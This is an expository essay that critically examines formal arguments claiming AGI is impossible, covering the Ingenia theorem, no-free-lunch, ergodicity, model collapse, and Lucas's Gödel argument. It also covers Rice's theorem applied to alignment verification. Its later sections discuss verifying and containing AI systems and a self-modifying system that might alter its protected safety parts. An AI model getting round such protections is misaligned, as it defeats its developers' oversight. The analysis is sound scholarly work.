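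If a perfect program exists, *M* will sometimes return a program that beats chance by a detectable margin, and running *M* enough times makes this almost certain. If no good program exists, *M* can't return one. So *M* would give a fast solution to an NP-hard problem, which contradicts a version of P ≠ NP that also covers algorithms that make random choices. If that version is true, *M* doesn't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia theorem.

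### The distribution changes halfway through

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, pointed out that *D* stands for two different things. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce AI-by-Learning, *D* is the distribution of human behaviour. In the second step of the reduction, *D* is whatever distribution the Perfect-vs-Chance instance supplies, as long as a computer can sample from it in polynomial time. A method might learn human behaviour very well but fail on strings drawn from the instance's distribution. It would then return nothing useful even when a perfect program existed, and the reduction would give the wrong answer.

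If *D* can be any distribution of this kind, the proof works, but it shows only that some easily computed functions can't be learned efficiently from examples, which computer scientists have known in outline since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984. If *D* is human behaviour, the theorem is relevant to the conclusion, but nobody has shown that Perfect-vs-Chance reduces to that case. As with hallucination, the order of the quantifiers matters. The proof shows that every fast method fails on some distribution, while the conclusion requires one particular distribution on which every fast method fails.

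Guerzhoy argues that human behaviour is far from arbitrary. A record of human chess moves has to reflect the rules of chess, and photographs have a well-studied statistical structure. The known examples of unlearnable distributions look quite different. In one, the "behaviour" is the output of a cryptographic hash function, which engineers design so that nobody can feasibly work back to the input. Van Rooij stresses that the proof covers only distributions a computer can sample efficiently, but this restriction doesn't help much, because a computer can also efficiently produce endless garbled strings that no human would write.

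The same problem undermines the claim that Ingenia's ideal conditions give a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Ingenia has cleaner data than any company, but needs a method that works on every distribution, while a company only needs one that works on human behaviour.

"Human-like" changes its meaning too, from doing slightly better than chance in the theorem to having something close to a human mind in the conclusion. Van Rooij and colleagues connect the two by saying that existing systems fail even the low standard, which is hard to believe. If as many as 10²⁴ of the 4 × 10²⁸ possible 20-character strings were acceptable replies to some remark, a random string would be acceptable once in 40,000 tries, so a chatbot that gave an acceptable reply once in 100 tries would do 400 times better than chance. A defender could correctly answer that the standard concerns what happens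 as situations grow without limit, but then the theorem doesn't support a prediction about the next few decades.

They also write that AI systems will be wrong in exponentially many situations. These errors can still be rare, for the same reason that infinitely many hallucinations can be rare.

When AI systems look human-like, van Rooij and colleagues reply that the people who think so haven't tested them critically enough. This is sensible advice for experimenters, since stricter tests have exposed some supposed likenesses as superficial. But it is a weak defence of the theorem, because it means no good result could count against the theorem.

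Guerzhoy doesn't claim that AGI is possible, and he agrees that nobody has proved it inevitable. A version of his critique appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the original paper. Members of the original group have since repeated their conclusion and cited the 2024 proof for it.

### The proves-too-much test

Guerzhoy also shows that the argument contains an error, without locating it. He replaces "AGI" throughout the proof with "image recognition in ImageNet". ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, because the proof assumes only one thing about *D*, that a computer can sample from it efficiently. If the argument were sound, it would therefore show that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable too. But in 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network that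 classified the photographs well.

This is an example of the proves-too-much test, which checks whether the same argument would also rule out something known to exist. You apply it by writing down the argument, replacing its subject with something that exists or that people have already done, and looking for a step that no longer holds. If every step still holds, the argument has a flaw. The test doesn't identify the flaw or show that the original conclusion is false.

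Guerzhoy's second substitute is the task of learning whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255. This task is defined for images of any size, so it avoids a possible objection to the ImageNet example, that ImageNet is a single finite collection while intractability concerns how difficulty grows with input size. The brightness task is certainly easy to learn, yet the substitution works just as well.

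A better way to resist the test is to find a step that is true of the original subject but false of the substitute. One candidate is that human cognition is domain-general, as Van Rooij and colleagues stress. People can cope with an unbounded range of situations, while a chess program has a fixed board and fixed rules. This is a real difference between human cognition and image recognition, but the proof doesn't use it. The formal problem requires only that Ingenia's programming language can express simple things such as logical circuits or basic neural networks, and no condition in it makes *D* domain-general.

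Guerzhoy considers how someone might build that condition in. People can follow almost any algorithm with pen and paper, so perhaps human behaviour includes the outputs of functions that are impossible to learn. He raises several problems with this. Including the written working in the data may make the task much easier, because the learner can study the steps, while leaving it out can make the task unnatural. Nobody could predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret one-time pad (a random key used once), but another human couldn't either, so failing at this hardly makes a system less human-like. Computer code may also already exist for most algorithms that people carry out, and that code could be in the training data. A repaired proof would have to show that the unlearnable part of human behaviour matters when we ask whether an AI is human-like.

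### Evolution and children

Van Rooij and colleagues also go beyond learning from data, writing that there is no way to automate the creation of minds. Evolution is an obvious test of this wider claim, because it is a physical process that produced human minds without anyone designing them. The first section described a version of this test, Guerzhoy's argument that a sceptic must either doubt P ≠ NP or accept that something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth.

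The best reply is that evolution solved a different problem. It didn't have to match samples of human behaviour, and producing some other language-using creature would also have counted as a success. The Ingenia theorem therefore doesn't apply to evolution. But this reply also weakens the wider claim, because an engineer who wants a generally intelligent machine doesn't have to match the human distribution either.

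Another reply, which Guerzhoy mentions, appeals to a selection effect. Only planets where language users evolved have anyone on them to ask how it happened, so its happening here is poor evidence that it was likely. This point about probability is fair, but it requires the sceptic to believe that human minds were an extraordinary stroke of luck. A more modest reply is that no company has the billions of years and the whole planet that evolution had.

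Children are a closer match for Ingenia. In under 20 years, they learn to behave like the people around them from a limited sample of human behaviour. Evolution has already adapted their brains to the task, but the theorem lets Ingenia use any learning method, including one that starts with the same adaptations. Finding such a method may be the hard part, and the theorem doesn't estimate how hard that is.

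### No free lunch

Inductive bias is a learning method's built-in preference for some patterns over others. Convolutional neural networks, for example, detect the same small features in every part of an image. This suits photographs, where an edge or an eye can appear anywhere. The no-free-lunch theorems show that every method needs an inductive bias, and people sometimes cite them as proof that general intelligence can't exist.

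Suppose a lamp was on every evening from Monday to Wednesday, and three learners have to predict its state on Thursday and Friday evening. The table shows how many of the two predictions each learner gets right under each of the four possible outcomes.

| Thursday, Friday | Learner predicts on, on | Learner predicts off, off | Learner predicts on, off |
|---|---|---|---|
| on, on | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| on, off | 1 | 1 | 2 |
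| off, on | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| off, off | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the four outcomes are equally likely, every learner averages 50% accuracy, however it uses the data from the first three days. Any prediction for Thursday is right in two rows and wrong in the other two, and the same is true for Friday. David Wolpert published a general version of this result in 1996 that holds for any number of unseen inputs.

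The result depends on the assumption that all the outcomes are still equally likely after the learner has seen the data, which means the past carries no information about the future. If "on, on" instead has a probability of 70% and the other outcomes 10% each, a learner that predicts "on, on" is right 80% of the time on average, while one that predicts "off, off" is right only 20% of the time. As Guerzhoy notes, no model is necessarily better than another on an arbitrary problem, but a good model exists for any particular computable function.

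In a no-free-lunch theorem, "general" means averaged over every logically possible problem, with each weighted equally. Humans and machines both score 50% by this standard. An argument that uses it to show that machines can't be generally intelligent would show the same about people, so it gives no reason to think that machines can't match us.

The Ingenia theorem differs from a no-free-lunch theorem because its obstacle is computing time. In the "perfect" case of Perfect-vs-Chance, a short program fits the data, so with unlimited time and enough samples, Ingenia could try every program up to the size limit and find one that predicts well. In the lamp example, no amount of computing time would help.

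Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also used "general" differently when they argued in public in December 2025 about whether general intelligence exists. LeCun said that it doesn't, because human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that, by the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system must specialise to some degree. He used "general" to mean that a system's architecture could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he thought that brains and large AI models both come close to this.

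LeCun answered that the dispute was largely about vocabulary, and supported his usage with a calculation. If we treat the optic nerve as a million fibres that are each on or off, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible yes-or-no functions of what the eye sends to the brain. A brain with 10¹⁴ synapses, each described by 32 bits, has at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) configurations, so it can represent almost none of those functions. The calculation is correct, but the result would be much the same for any physical object, including any computer. So although it is a good reason not to call humans universal, it gives us no reason to think that a machine can't do what humans do.

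### Non-ergodic systems

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) defend their 2022 book's thesis that AGI is mathematically impossible. They describe humans and their surroundings as complex systems, in which many interacting processes keep changing and never settle into equilibrium. Computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models, so if nobody can obtain an adequate model of such a system, no computer can reproduce its behaviour. The formal part of their argument concerns ergodicity.

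A process is ergodic, roughly, if averaging one history over a long time gives the same result as averaging many parallel histories at a single moment. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's money is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1.05, so if many players start with $100 each, their average holding after 100 rounds is about $13,150, pulled up by a few enormous winners. But a typical player wins 50 rounds and loses 50. Each win and loss together multiply the player's money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the player ends with about 52 cents.

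Landgrebe and Smith connect this with machine learning through the theory of why trained models work on new cases. The standard guarantees assume that the cases a model meets in use come from the same distribution as its training data. They argue that if the process behind the data is non-ergodic, the two distributions will differ, and good results in training don't guarantee good results in use. They conclude that nobody can adequately sample human intelligence or its environment, since both are non-ergodic.

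But a non-ergodic process can still be learnable. Suppose a single coin toss decides whether a lamp stays on forever or off forever. The average over many such lamps is half on, but the average over time for any one lamp is either fully on or fully off. The process is therefore non-ergodic by their definition, yet one glance at the lamp is enough to predict its whole future. The gamble is learnable too, because anyone who watches a few hundred rounds can estimate the multipliers and their odds, which stay the same in every round. Landgrebe and Smith reply that such simple examples don't generalise to real complex systems. Perhaps they don't, but then the argument depends on complexity, and the definition of ergodicity adds little to it.

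When training and use really do differ, a model loses its guarantee, but it may still work. Landgrebe and Smith go further and predict that machines won't cope with token sequences absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is already false, since chatbots cope with the paragraphs people type into them, most of which have never appeared anywhere before. Landgrebe and Smith presumably mean sequences that are new in some deeper way, which their argument needs to define.

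We can test whether the argument proves too much by substituting the human brain for the computer. A brain also has only past experience to go on and has to act in the same changing world. Landgrebe and Smith hold that it can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, which is what they mean by intelligence. As materialists, they also regard the brain as entirely physical. If the brain can cope with non-ergodic processes, then at least one physical system can, and the argument is incomplete without a further reason why a computer couldn't.

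They answer that nobody could obtain the model, because an exact simulation of a brain would require the initial state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody can measure. They add that even a perfect simulation would only reproduce one possible history of one brain, without predicting the open environment around it. The first point is a good objection to copying a particular brain atom by atom. They concede a lot with the second, because one possible history of one brain is all that any person has. A machine that reproduced it would be as intelligent as that person, whether or not it could predict its environment.

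William Rapaport, a colleague of Smith's at the University at Buffalo, had made a related objection to the book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He asks why AGI should need a perfect model. Human drivers have accidents, so it makes sense to judge a self-driving car by whether it has fewer serious ones, not by whether a mathematical proof shows that it will never have any. People act on partial models of the world, and Rapaport thinks they have to, because a mind that tried to take everything into account would be too overwhelmed to act. He also doubts that AGI researchers need to copy the brain, since a system that reached the range of human ability by other means would be enough.

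Rapaport finds two meanings of "cannot" in Landgrebe and Smith's book. It can mean that no currently known mathematics can model complex systems, or that no mathematics ever could. Landgrebe and Smith assert the second and compare it with the halting problem, but Rapaport thinks their evidence supports only the first. A proof by contradiction shows that the halting problem is unsolvable, and they offer no comparable proof. He adds that they come close to defining complex systems as those that can't be modelled predictively, which would leave open whether human cognition is one. A complex systems textbook they cite even describes such systems as algorithmic.

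The 2026 defence doesn't remove this ambiguity. Landgrebe and Smith still say that no machine will ever achieve AGI. But they also say that a complex system's behaviour isn't uncomputable once its workings are known, and that their view is compatible with simulating a brain in principle. They now maintain that the models can't be obtained in practice. That could turn out to be true, but it is a prediction about future science that doesn't follow from the definition of ergodicity.

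Their best reply to Rapaport is that a nearly correct model may not stay nearly correct. In the book they say that approximations of complex systems drift away from reality exponentially. Rapaport mistakenly takes this to be a suggestion about the class NP, but the growth of an error over time is different from the number of steps a computation takes. The worry is reasonable. Small errors in a weather forecast also grow quickly, and forecasters deal with them by feeding in new measurements every few hours. A machine that acts in the world can do the same, so the growth of errors limits how far ahead it can plan without new measurements.

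## Check that real systems meet the assumptions

A theorem covers only the systems that satisfy its assumptions, so the next step is to list the assumptions and compare each one with the AI systems that companies build or could build. Some mismatches are harmless, such as the one between a laptop's finite memory and the unlimited tape in the halting theorem. Others remove the obstacle that the theorem describes. You can tell which kind a mismatch is by relaxing the assumption a little and checking whether the conclusion still holds. If it doesn't, the theorem doesn't support a claim about the real system.

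### Models that learn from their own output

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before. Rare events disappeared first, and later models drifted far from the original data. The researchers called this model collapse.

One cause is easy to reproduce with a bag of 100 coloured balls. You draw a ball, note its colour and put it back, 100 times. You then fill a new bag with 100 balls matching the colours you noted, and repeat the process. A colour with only one ball has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first round, and once gone, it can't return. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) gives the general rule. If diversity is the chance that two random draws differ in colour, each round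 of *N* draws multiplies it, on average, by 1 − 1/*N*. With 100 draws per round, about 0.7% of the original diversity is left after 500 rounds.

This process throws away the old bag every round. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that models avoid collapse if developers add synthetic data to the real data instead of replacing the real data. In the ball example, suppose each round adds 100 new balls and removes none. The expected diversity is then multiplied by 1 − 1/(100 × 2²) in the first round, 1 − 1/(100 × 3²) in the second, and so on. These factors approach 1 so quickly that the expected diversity never falls below 99.3% of its starting value, even though the original balls become a tiny fraction of the total.

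Whether the growing bag "collapses" depends on the definition. In the position paper *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) counted eight definitions in the literature, some of which conflict. The growing bag collapses under definitions that count any deterioration, but not under those that require deterioration without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues also argued that several of the most alarming predictions assume conditions that developers can easily avoid.

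### A theorem about self-improvement, and its correction

In January 2026 Hector Zenil, a researcher at King's College London, posted a paper on whether language models can improve themselves by training on their own output. He assumed that each model learns to match a probability distribution and that the share of fresh outside data shrinks towards zero, and concluded that the models would end up degraded. According to Web Directions, a blogger then summarised the paper under the title "AI Cannot Self Improve and Math behind PROVES IT!" But Zenil had stated in the paper that his results do not cover every form of recursive self-improvement, and had exempted systems with fixed axioms, external objectives or reliable checkers.

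The revision of September 2026, which has two co-authors and a new title, withdraws two of the earlier formulations as too strong. One was the condition about outside data. Zenil and colleagues now use a simple model in which *P* is the distribution of the outside data and *Q*ₜ is the AI model after *t* rounds. In round *s*, a share *a*ₛ of the training target comes from *P* and the rest comes from the current model. The error after *t* rounds is then

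*Q*ₜ − *P* = (1 − *a*₀)(1 − *a*₁)...(1 − *a*ₜ₋₁) × (*Q*₀ − *P*)

Suppose a word makes up 2% of the outside text but 10% of the model's output, an error of eight percentage points. After a round with 25% outside data, the word makes up 0.25 × 2% + 0.75 × 10% = 8% of the output. The error is now six points, 75% of what it was. So the product in the formula is the fraction of the initial error that remains.

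| Share of outside data in round *s*, starting from *s* = 0 | Error left after 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | After 1,000 rounds | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 35% | 0.5% | Practically none | None |
| 1/(*s* + 2), or 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... | 9% | 2% | 0.1% | None |
| 1/(*s* + 2)², or 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, ... | 55% | 51% | 50% | 50% |

With shares of 1/(*s* + 2), the factors are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, so the product of the first *t* factors is 1/(*t* + 1). Squaring the shares changes the factors to 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, and their product never falls below one half.

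In both cases the share of outside data shrinks to zero, but the error disappears in only one. Whether the error disappears depends on the sum of the shares. Since 1 − *a* is never more than e⁻ᵃ, the remaining error is at most e raised to minus that sum. The series 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... grows without limit, so it drives the error to zero, while 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ... never exceeds 0.65. A steady supply of outside data is therefore enough to correct the model, but it isn't necessary. Web Directions blamed the headlines and called the mathematics fine, but the paper's own condition was wrong as well.

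The other retraction concerns the data-processing inequality, a theorem which states that processing data cannot add information about the data's source. Zenil and colleagues no longer suggest that methods which favour short programs can escape it. They show that the inequality is too weak to rule out a model learning from its own output. Suppose one of 1,024 drawers contains a key. The contents of all the drawers determine where the key is, which is 10 bits of information. Someone who has opened half of them has 5.5 bits on average, and gets the rest by opening more. The searcher keeps learning even though the total information in the drawers stays the same. Similarly, a large number determines its own factors, but a computer still has to work to find them.

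### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats each round as an exact mixture, but a real model learns from a finite sample, which adds random error. Zenil and colleagues prove that the error still disappears if the sum of the shares of outside data grows without limit and so does the sample size multiplied by the share. Shares of 1/(*s* + 2) with samples of (*s* + 2)² examples meet both conditions, but the samples then have to grow from four examples in the first round to about a million in the thousandth. A constant 10% share with a constant sample size doesn't meet the second condition. The outside data keep pulling the model back towards *P*, but each round adds new random error.

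The formula also assumes that *P* stays fixed and that training finds the intended mixture, neither of which is guaranteed in practice.

More importantly, the formula measures only how close the model is to *P*. If *P* is human writing, a model with no error imitates human writing perfectly, and nothing in the formula makes it better than that. Training a model purely to imitate its own output doesn't improve it either. When a new model *R* learns from the output of an old model *Q*, its expected loss is the entropy of *Q*, which *R* can't change, plus a penalty for differing from *Q*. The penalty is zero only when *R* equals *Q*. Zenil and colleagues therefore conclude that exact self-training just copies the model, and that any improvement must come from another criterion.

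### Training against a checker

Developers who want a model to improve usually supply such a criterion. Web Directions mentions AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, with the rules of the game determining the winner. Companies also train language models on the models' own attempts at programming and mathematics, using test suites or proof checkers to reward successful attempts.

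Suppose a model gives a correct proof for 20% of problems of some type. If a new model learns to imitate all of its proofs, the new model will also be right 20% of the time. If a proof checker first discards the wrong proofs and the new model imitates only the rest, then in the ideal case it will be right every time. Nobody added human writing, so the share of outside data is zero in every round, and according to the formula nothing should ever change. The formula doesn't apply because the training target is no longer a mixture of *P* and the old model's output. Zenil and colleagues accept this, and write that in self-play, formal mathematics and program optimisation, the proportion of human material can approach zero while the system still receives correction.

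A checker can't help with a problem the model never solves, because there is no correct solution to keep. If a test suite misses a bug, training will reward programs that contain it. In science, experiments can serve as the checker, but they may be slow, and someone has to decide what to measure.

The best remaining argument in the revised paper rests on this last difficulty. An "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines that design better ones still, would have to reach fields with no fixed score, and the system might have to improve its own methods of evaluation. If closely related models supply the proposals, the targets and the judgements, a rising score may only mean that they agree with each other more. This worry is reasonable, but no theorem in the paper shows that it can't be overcome. Estimating how fast such a loop would run, if it worked, is a task for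 economic models of self-improvement.

The paper's subtitle still states that self-improvement is not near "without symbolic model synthesis". Zenil and colleagues apply this phrase to any system, neural or not, that builds and tests explicit things such as programs or equations. A language model that writes a program, runs it and fixes the errors seems to qualify. They also describe recent systems, including Fable and Astra, as no longer purely statistical language models. So by their own account, we can't infer what these systems can do from the limits of pure self-imitation.

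### Rice's theorem

Arguments about verification raise the same issue. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that extends the halting problem to almost any question about a program's behaviour. He proved that if some programs compute functions with a given property and others don't, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has that property.

The proof turns a verifier into a solution to the halting problem. Suppose a verifier *V* can tell whether any program is safe. Let *U* be some unsafe program, and suppose that a program which never outputs anything counts as safe. To find out whether a program *M* halts on an input *i*:

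1. Write a program *T* that first runs *M* on *i*, throws away the result, and then behaves exactly like *U*.
2. If *M* halts, *T* goes on to behave like *U*, so it is unsafe. If *M* runs forever, *T* never outputs anything, so it is safe.
3. Run *V* on *T*. Its answer reveals whether *M* halts.

No algorithm can decide this for every *M* and *i*, so *V* can't exist. If silence counts as unsafe, the same argument works with a safe program in place of *U*.

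*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies this to alignment, the question of whether an AI system does what its designers intend. The paper assumes that the designers have already specified what they want as a "judge" function, which takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. Even then, no algorithm can decide for every AI system whether the judge would accept all of its outputs.

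Rice's theorem applies only to properties of behaviour. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) notes that a computer can easily check whether a Turing machine has at most 100 states, because that is a fact about the machine's description. Some traits people care about may not fit the theorem either. Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) had used a similar argument to conclude that deciding whether a superintelligent machine can be contained is impossible. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) uses a different formal framework for machine traits and concludes instead that Rice's theorem can't in general settle such questions. Containment, for example, depends partly on what a machine is connected to, so two machines running the same program can differ in whether they can be contained.

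### Choosing one program

A verifier in Rice's sense has to handle every possible program, including ones like *T*, whose safety depends on an unrelated computation. But a developer needs only one good program, and can choose one whose safety is easy to prove. Melo and colleagues' main recommendation is to start with components that provably have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. This gives infinitely many systems that are guaranteed to have the property.

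One of their examples is a network that looks at an image and outputs its confidence that the image shows a cat. The output should be between 0 and 1, but the network might return 1.7, so the developer adds a last step that turns anything above 1 into 1 and anything below 0 into 0. As long as the network finishes, the final output is now always in the right range. Proving this takes one line and doesn't require understanding the network.

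The same trick works with any judge function that a computer can run. The system calculates an answer, passes it to the judge, and replaces it with a harmless default if the judge rejects it. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the system slower and perhaps less accurate, and that writing the judge is the main difficulty. Nobody knows how to write a judge that checks whether an answer does no harm, although one that checks whether a number is between 0 and 1 is trivial to write.

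They also want every system to be guaranteed to halt, and claim that this would make its other properties, including alignment, decidable. That is true only if the number of possible inputs is finite, as it is in their examples of neural networks. For any program *M*, we can write another that accepts a whole number *n*, runs *M* for *n* steps, and outputs something harmful if *M* has halted by then and "hello" otherwise. This second program always halts, but it is safe for every *n* exactly when *M* never halts, so no algorithm can decide for every program of this kind whether it is safe.

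A language model with a limit on the length of its reply always stops, but an agent that calls it repeatedly may not. A judge that looks at one reply at a time also doesn't check what the replies do together. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps, but this would also limit what the agent can do.

### Finite machines and fixed budgets

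Like the halting theorem, Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is finite. A network that accepts inputs of *L* bits has 2ᴸ possible inputs, which a verifier could check in principle but not in practice. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of 20 tokens. A verifier that checked a billion billion of them each second would need 10⁸² seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Melo and colleagues suggest designing systems with closer to 2⁸⁰ cases to check. Even then, a million machines, each checking a billion cases a second, would need about 38 years.

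But a system can be verified without checking every case. The proof about the cat classifier, for example, covers all images at once. So the large numbers rule out exhaustive checking, but a particular system may still have a short proof of safety.

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines AGI relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a measure of performance, and a finite budget of computing time, memory and other resources. It then uses Rice's theorem to argue that no algorithm can correctly decide which agents qualify. But the proof of Rice's theorem needs a program that may have to run another program for any length of time before it does anything else. An agent with a fixed time limit can't do that. If there are finitely many tasks and the agent has to stop after a million steps, a certifier can run it on every task and calculate the score. Rice's theorem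 therefore doesn't establish the paper's conclusion, though certification may well be infeasible.

A company could estimate the score instead of proving it. If it tests an agent on 10,000 tasks drawn at random from the distribution, the measured success rate will be within about 1.4 percentage points of the true one, with 95% confidence. The estimate applies to real use only if the tasks there come from the same distribution. The test also gives little information about very rare failures, which may matter most for safety.

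### Self-modifying systems

Gumbau Mezquita replies to the argument from finite machines. He accepts that a verifier can, in principle, check a single machine of a given size, but he thinks a guarantee about AGI must cover every finite machine it might turn itself into. He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the logical sentences that are true in every finite structure. The theorem requires that there be no limit on the size of the structures. If the sentence uses a fixed set of symbols and the structures can have at most a trillion elements, there are only finitely many cases to check, so the problem is decidable. An AI system with a fixed limit on its hardware is bounded in this way, although there are still far too many cases to check in practice.

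He concludes that, for a fixed system, no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A sound verifier never approves an unsafe system, a complete one approves every safe system, and a tractable one works in a feasible amount of time. Developers can do without completeness, just as programmers can use a loop-catching tool that sometimes returns "unknown". A safety verifier could reject any AI system that it couldn't prove safe. It might then reject every system capable enough to be useful, but the theorem doesn't show whether it would.

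Gumbau Mezquita then asks whether a safe system will remain safe after it changes its own code. Rice's theorem again implies that no algorithm can answer this for every system and every way of changing. He infers that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate, and that such a system is narrow rather than general.

The cat classifier is a counterexample to the first part of this. If the network can rewrite everything except its last step, as many times as needed, and each calculation has a time limit, its behaviour can keep changing forever while its output always stays between 0 and 1. Gumbau Mezquita allows for protections of this kind, but he regards them as sacrifices, some of which restrict how a system may change. On that reading, a "general" system is one that can rewrite all of its own code, which is different from being able to do a wide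 range of tasks. People are the usual example of general intelligence, and they can't rewrite their own brains at will. The developer has to ensure that a capable system can't alter the protected part. Whether it can depends on how the system is built and what it has access to.

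## Find the premise that carries a philosophical conclusion

When a formal result is used to support a philosophical conclusion, at least one premise connecting the two must also be philosophical, because a proof can cover minds or consciousness only under a mathematical definition. Readers can judge the argument by finding that premise and asking whether it is easier to believe than the conclusion. Someone with stronger reasons to doubt the conclusion than to believe the premise can reasonably accept the theorem and reject the premise.

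### Gödel's incompleteness theorems

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference so exact that a computer can check every step of a proof. A computer can therefore list the system's theorems, so writers on this subject treat a formal system and a machine that outputs theorems as interchangeable. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

In 1931 Kurt Gödel published two theorems about every consistent formal system *F* that includes basic arithmetic:

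- First incompleteness theorem: there is a statement of arithmetic that *F* can neither prove nor refute.
- Second incompleteness theorem: *F* cannot prove the statement "*F* is consistent".

Gödel gave every formula and every proof a number, so that a claim about what *F* can prove becomes a claim about whole numbers. He then constructed a statement *G* that amounts to "*F* does not prove *G*". Suppose *F* did prove *G*. *F* can verify any finite calculation, including a check of that proof, so it would also prove that *G* is provable, which is the negation of *G*. *F* would then be inconsistent. So if *F* is consistent, it doesn't prove *G*, and *G* is true because that is all it claims. (To show that *F* can't refute *G* either, Gödel needed slightly more than consistency. Barkley Rosser later removed the extra assumption by choosing a different statement.)

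The second theorem follows because this reasoning can be formalized in *F*, so *F* proves "if *F* is consistent, then *G*". If *F* also proved "*F* is consistent", it would prove *G*, which it can't do.

### From incompleteness to minds

The philosopher John Lucas thought that the first theorem proves mechanism false, mechanism being the view that a mind is a kind of machine. The argument of Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, goes like this:

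1. Any machine that outputs truths of arithmetic corresponds to a formal system *F*.
2. If *F* is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, the machine can't output *G* as true.
3. A human being can see that *G* is true.
4. So the human can do something that the machine can't, and is not that machine.
5. The same goes for any other machine, so no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

Adding *G* to the machine's axioms produces a new machine with a new *G* of its own, and the same is true if engineers give it a rule for adding such statements indefinitely. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which the mechanist has to name one definite machine, and Lucas then looks for something it can't do. Alan Turing had objected that beating one machine at a time is a petty triumph, since another machine could always answer the question. Lucas replied that he was trying to show only that minds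 are different from machines, not that they are superior, and that one difference is enough for that.

His conclusion is narrower than it sounds. He allows that engineers might one day build something so complex that it answers the Gödel question correctly. He would then say they had created a mind, which was no longer a machine in his sense.

The third step is the disputed one. Gödel proved only that *G* is true *if F* is consistent, and *F* can prove this conditional as well. The human surpasses the machine only if the human also knows that *F* is consistent.

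### Knowing our own consistency

If a person is a machine corresponding to *F*, then knowing that *F* is consistent means knowing that one's own mathematical reasoning is consistent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* distinguishes two objections that Hilary Putnam raised to this premise. We may be consistent but unable to establish it, as Gödel's second theorem would lead us to expect if we are machines. Or we may be inconsistent machines, in which case Gödel's theorems don't apply to us.

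Lucas answers that human inconsistencies are mistakes, like the occasional malfunction of a machine. In standard logic an inconsistent system proves every statement, whereas people are selective about what they assert and withdraw a claim when someone shows that it leads to a contradiction. This is a good reply to the suggestion that we are wildly inconsistent, but it doesn't rule out a contradiction that nobody has found yet. Lucas himself notes that naive set theory seemed like common sense until it turned out to be inconsistent. He concedes that the most we can have is "a system believed to be consistent, but not provably so".

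Lucas also argues that the second theorem rules out only a proof inside the system, so a mind may use informal arguments from outside it. Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of ordinary arithmetic by stepping outside it, but his proof relies on assumptions whose consistency we can also question. A mathematician can step outside arithmetic, but it isn't clear how anyone could step outside all of their own reasoning. Finally, Lucas argues that we have to assume our own consistency to think at all. But having to assume it wouldn't make it true, and a machine could make the same assumption.

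A fallible machine that corrects itself can also escape Gödel's theorems, though he claims otherwise. Suppose a machine takes up computer programs one at a time, outputs a statement that each never halts, and keeps running all of them, withdrawing a statement whenever its program halts. It makes many errors but eventually corrects them all. The statements it never withdraws are exactly the true ones. By the halting theorem, no algorithm can list those, so no formal system proves exactly those statements. They even include the consistency of every consistent formal system, because "*F* is consistent" means that a program searching *F* for a contradiction never halts. The machine never identifies which of its current statements will survive, and people are in much the same position.

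Some machines also have a Gödel statement that nobody can simply "see" to be true. One example is a machine that uses the usual axioms of arithmetic plus Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the conjecture is false, the usual axioms are enough to verify a counterexample, so the enlarged system is inconsistent. If it is true, all the axioms are true and the system is consistent. Knowing that the system is consistent therefore means knowing that the conjecture is true, which nobody could prove when Lucas wrote.

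Lucas could fairly reply that nobody would offer this machine as a model of him, since it asserts something he doesn't. But Paul Benacerraf's 1967 objection applies to the machines a mechanist would offer. A system that matched all of a person's mathematical ability would probably be too complicated for the person to understand well enough to find its Gödel statement. Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help. They could help write the statement down, which is a mechanical task once someone has specified the system. But the argument requires knowing that the system is consistent, which is much harder when the system is that complex.

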